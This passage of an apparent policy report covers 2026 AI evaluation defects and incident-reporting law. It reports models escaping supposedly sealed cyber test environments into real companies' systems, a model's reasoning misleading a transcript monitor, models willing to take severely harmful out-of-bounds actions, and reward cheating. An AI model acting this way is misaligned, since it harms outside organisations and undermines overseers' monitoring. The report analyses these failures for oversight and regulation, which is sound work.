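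OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which rewarded responses contained goblins, some of the model's responses were used for supervised fine-tuning, and the model became more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many more mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

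OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

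The instruction is a workaround, like one a software maker might issue before a fix is ready. It suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets users turn off the instruction and bring back the mentions of goblins.

The goblins were also easier to trace because people could see them. Users complained, employees shared examples, and a simple word count measured the problem. If a model instead learns to leave a certain kind of remark out of its reasoning, nobody will complain, and a word count won't reveal the omission unless researchers know how often the remark should have appeared.

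### Why the models stayed in use

Neither company appears to have restricted or withdrawn a model because its reasoning had been exposed to graders. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to only a small group of outside customers, but did not present this as a response to the error.

Anthropic's reason was that the errors it had found in training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose significant safety risks "for a model at this capability level". It judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. Redwood adds that Anthropic's case did not rely much on the ability to monitor the chain of thought, so losing some of that ability did not undermine the rest of the case.

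The argument also seems to apply to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, since both are less capable than Mythos Preview. But Anthropic largely excluded outside use of Mythos Preview from its assessment because so few customers had access. It expected the general public, governments and other companies to use Opus 4.6, so its conclusion about Mythos Preview does not fully apply to that model.

OpenAI kept its models in service because it had found no substantial damage to their monitorability. This was reasonable on the evidence, and Redwood agreed that the models were not yet capable enough for their misalignment to pose a catastrophic risk directly. But the decision had less support than the one at Beaver Valley, where the owner had an estimate in degrees for each error and a date for the new analysis. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had evidence that the effect was too small for its tests to detect,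 and it did not repeat the training.

Both companies' reasons will weaken as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged that the level of rigour that allowed its errors would be insufficient for more capable models. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was investing significantly more computing power in chain-of-thought monitoring so that it could intervene faster when a model misbehaves. As OpenAI relies more on those monitors, another undetected grading error could do more harm.

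## 2026: misconfigured AI tests, and what the law requires to be reported

A faulty test environment, unlike a grader that sees a model's reasoning, can harm other organisations before anyone notices. In 2026, developers gave AI models exercises in breaking into simulated computers, and some of the models reached real ones. Irregular, which tests models for developers, had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

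### One open connection, four developers

In these exercises, called capture the flag, a model must find a piece of information hidden on another machine. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website.

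Anthropic found the fault after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

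| Tests | When it happened | Developer learned | Those affected learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three) | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By September | September |
| OpenAI | May | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | May | Late July | Not known | 5 August |
| Google, three incidents | May | Late July | Not known | 18 September |

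The May dates come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which applies them to all four companies, although Anthropic's own incidents began earlier. The two organisations Anthropic reached on 27 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic later notified everyone affected.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) each told the public six days after they found out, while Google took about seven weeks. According to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), Meta named neither its model nor the affected company, and promised a full account once it had all the facts. The longest delays came before the developers found out, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened them.

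The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem in its own tests. It deliberately gave models internet access but did not explain how they could use it. The tests began on 25 July. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and the public learned of it the next day.

### Searching again, and changing the explanation

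Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found these tests in August while preparing transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation, and discovered a fourth incident in them. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

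That assessment also revised Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July the company had called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote.

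Constantin had argued that one misconfigured environment is evidence about how suppliers are managed, whereas four separate escapes would have been evidence about the models. Anthropic's later tests suggest that both supplier management and the models need attention. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Closing the internet connection removes the immediate danger but does not change the models' willingness to take such actions.

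Irregular published its findings in August, without dates or a total number of incidents. It argued that the cases were "not materially separate" because they came from a single evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents can share a cause and still be separate. He is right. Westinghouse's grouping of related code errors could at least make an estimate more accurate, but grouping intrusions has no such benefit. Each affected organisation has to check its own systems, so the number of organisations matters even if one setting explains all the intrusions.

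### What the developers paused

| Who | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All cyber evaluations, on 23 July | Internal and external evaluations, by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks | Most of it by 31 August, but not some high-risk environments |
| Irregular | The affected tests of OpenAI's models | Not known |
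| UK AISI | Related evaluations, on 28 July | Not known |
| OpenAI | Some training | After two weeks |

Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's pause in training alongside Anthropic's. OpenAI's pause was part of its response to the Hugging Face attack, not to the open connection at Irregular. No regulator ordered any of these pauses.

The companies restricted tests and training but left their released models on sale. Anthropic justified this by saying that the tests had run without the safeguards it adds before release, which would have blocked the behaviour. Its later checks mostly support this. The filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped the first three incidents. But a new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

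Before external tests resumed, Anthropic asked outside testers to accept new conditions, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before every evaluation, testers should confirm that the environment is sealed and have the model try to get out under close supervision. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", since the second statement may be false. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and end any run that goes out of bounds.

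Testers should also check that the task can be solved. A model that can't reach its target often tries another way to finish, which makes it more likely to go outside the scope of the test. A model loses a point on an impossible problem in SWE-bench, but an impossible task in a cyber exercise with an open connection can lead it to target somebody else's computer.

### California's SB 53

California was the first American state with a law on safety incidents involving the most powerful AI models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or injury, the limit is 24 hours, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

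- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

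A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

These thresholds are far above anything that happened in the summer of 2026. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators that even OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The incidents in Irregular's tests did not meet it either.

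These cases fell outside the law mainly because they caused no injury or catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes this to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident and covers only tests meant to elicit deception. A capture-the-flag exercise has a different purpose. If a developer lost control of a model during one and the model injured somebody, the developer would have to report it.

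The duty also applies only to companies that develop frontier models. Irregular knew which developers its faulty environment had affected, but as a testing contractor it had no duty under SB 53 to tell them or the state. It nonetheless told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. Under Part 21, by contrast, a nuclear supplier that can't judge a hazard must inform its customers within five working days.

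Even if an incident had been reportable, the report might not have reached anyone who could use it. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and the copies sent to legislators may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the emergency office must publish anonymised annual summaries. The NRC, by contrast, uses firms' defect reports to warn other plants.

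Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Breaking it can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to another law firm, O'Melveny. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the OpenAI attack.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. The main difference for incident reports is the deadline, which will be 72 hours under the RAISE Act instead of SB 53's 15 days. The shorter deadline won't affect incidents that fall below the reporting threshold.

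Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks describe how a company intends to manage risks, but they do not oblige it to announce each error in the software it uses to measure those risks.

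### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A separate article covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants.

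A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta declined but remains bound by the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security sets these limits for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Limit |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
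| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

SB 53 has no equivalent to the second line of the table, because that line does not depend on an injury. An intrusion into a company's production systems looks like a cybersecurity breach, and the developer would have to decide whether it was serious. If it was, the five days, counted from 24 July, would have ended on 29 July, the day before Anthropic told the public.

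However, the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The exclusion does not clearly address exercises like Irregular's, which were supposed to be simulations but became real by accident. Under the code, though, developers should manage risks from early development onwards. It is also unclear how far the duty reaches when the test and the affected organisation are both outside the EU.

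### Three defects under each law

Suppose a developer discovers in the same week that a benchmark it uses has wrong answers, that its reward code has been reading chains of thought, and that a test environment that should be sealed is open to the internet.

| Duty | Wrong answers | Reward code that reads reasoning | Open test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | No | No | Only if it leads to injury or catastrophic harm |
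| RAISE Act incident report, from 2027 | No | No | As in California |
| EU incident report | No | No | Possibly, if it leads to a serious breach |
| EU code, update to the safety report on a model | If the error undermines the safety case | If the error undermines the safety case | If it leads to an incident or near miss that undermines the safety case |

Illinois would give the same answers if its officials apply thresholds of harm like California's.

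The wrong answers injure nobody, so they do not count as an incident in any jurisdiction. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A score from a test with undiscovered errors would normally be exempt. A developer that learned the score was wrong and kept using it as evidence that a model was safe would have a weaker defence.

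The reward code is harder to dismiss. If a model learned from the error to hide its intentions, and then deceived its developer and escaped its monitors, the fourth kind of incident in SB 53 might apply. But the developer would be reporting the deception, not the defect that may have made it possible. Before any such incident, the nearest duty in California is for large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, "with written updates, as appropriate", as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning could reasonably treat a defect there as grounds for an update, though the phrase may refer only to updating the schedule.

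The AI laws differ most clearly from nuclear law in the case of the open environment. If the developer finds the open connection before any model has used it, none of these laws requires an incident report. Part 21 covers deviations that *could* create a substantial safety hazard, whereas the AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require a report either, because it concerns attacks on products that are on sale.

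### When a European safety report proves wrong

A second duty in the EU code is closer to the nuclear rule on code errors. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code gives the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification.

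The code's examples include serious incidents, near misses, and developments that weaken the validity of earlier evaluations or otherwise indicate that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. A serious bug in evaluation code would be such a development. So the code requires an update when an evaluation proves wrong, if the error matters enough to the developer's argument.

| | Nuclear cooling rule | EU code |
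|---|---|---|
| What triggers a correction | Any error that changes the calculated fuel temperature | Grounds to believe that the safety justification is materially undermined |
| Numerical threshold | 50 °F for a 30-day report | None |
| Smaller errors | Reported once a year | No separate report |
| Time limit | 30 days or one year | A reasonable time |
| Size of the error | The owner must estimate it | The developer must explain the change |
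| Who sees it | The regulator, and usually the public | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |

The developer must give an update to the AI Office within five business days of finishing it. The update must include a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the change. In most cases, a developer must also provide an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, so some smaller corrections should reach the AI Office that way.

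But the code has no counterpart to Beaver Valley's running total. Suppose a developer finds a fault in each of five tests, and each fault made a model look slightly less capable of helping with a cyberattack. No single fault undermines the safety case, so none triggers an update, although the five together might undermine it. A careful developer would add up their effects, but the code does not require this or specify a method.

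The direction of the error also matters. METR's correction, for example, lowered the best models' 50% time horizons. A developer whose safety case used the old figures had overestimated its model's capabilities, so the correction would strengthen the case. Under the cooling rule, an owner reports errors in either direction.

Whether an error in the reward code requires an update depends on what the developer had claimed. For example, Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model's limited ability to reason without showing it. If the developer concludes that the argument still holds, the Code of Practice doesn't require an update. The developer makes that judgement first, as suppliers do under Part 21, though the AI Office can ask questions.

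### Whether AI needs a nuclear-style duty

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (March 2025) proposed a compulsory system for AI incidents and justified each part by comparing it with American rules for civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. The comparison is a good reason to think such a system is workable. However, the proposal covers models after deployment, but the incidents at Irregular involved tests that developers run before release. It also covers only incidents, whereas Part 21 and the cooling rule can bring an error to a regulator's attention years before any accident.

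The events of 2026 support the case for earlier reports. Four developers had used faulty environments from one supplier, Irregular, and each announced its part separately. A regulator that received the first report could have asked Irregular for a list of its customers and warned them all. KQED points out that nobody in government can tell how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, on a German website in May, that the company had not disclosed.

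One serious objection to a broad reporting duty is that nobody has agreed on what should count as dangerous. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that AI lacks accepted standards on dangerous behaviour, and that disclosure under a narrow law can produce the information legislators need to write better laws. The NRC can require a report of a 50 °F error because it has a limit of 2,200 °F to compare it with. No one knows how many points of error on a coding benchmark would correspond to a major loss of safety, and developers set many of their own limits in words rather than numbers.

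A low threshold could also produce a very large number of reports. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, partly because of the exposed reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that models could cheat. Most of these faults probably did not affect anyone's safety. The NRC expects few Part 21 reports because firms first screen out harmless deviations. An AI rule would need a similar filter, which would again require the missing threshold.

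This objection is strongest for benchmarks. It is much weaker for a test environment that should be sealed and isn't, because an inspector can check this without judging how capable or dangerous the model is. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would cover what happened in Irregular's tests, but neither of the other two defects.

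Voluntary disclosure has also achieved more than the law did. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which led Irregular to alert the other developers within days. Anthropic published an account of its mistakes, citing what it calls a "blameless postmortem culture", and later corrected the account. Companies might write shorter and more guarded accounts if each admission could bring a fine. A duty to report could reduce this risk by protecting prompt, honest reports and punishing concealment. Part 21 does roughly this when it penalises officers who knowingly fail to notify the NRC.

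But companies that disclose voluntarily also decide how much to disclose. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behaviour as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Anthropic chose to give METR broader access to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, including access to employees, for an initial eight weeks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that developers comply.

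California may expand the list of incidents that developers must report. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to extend it to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked for proposals on outside evaluators and on independent checks of companies' safety frameworks. Six days before the deadline, the Carnegie report argued that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Extending the law to loss of control would cover cases like Irregular's, but only once a model had reached a real system. A developer might still not have to report an open connection it found before a model used it, or safety tests that had been giving wrong answers.
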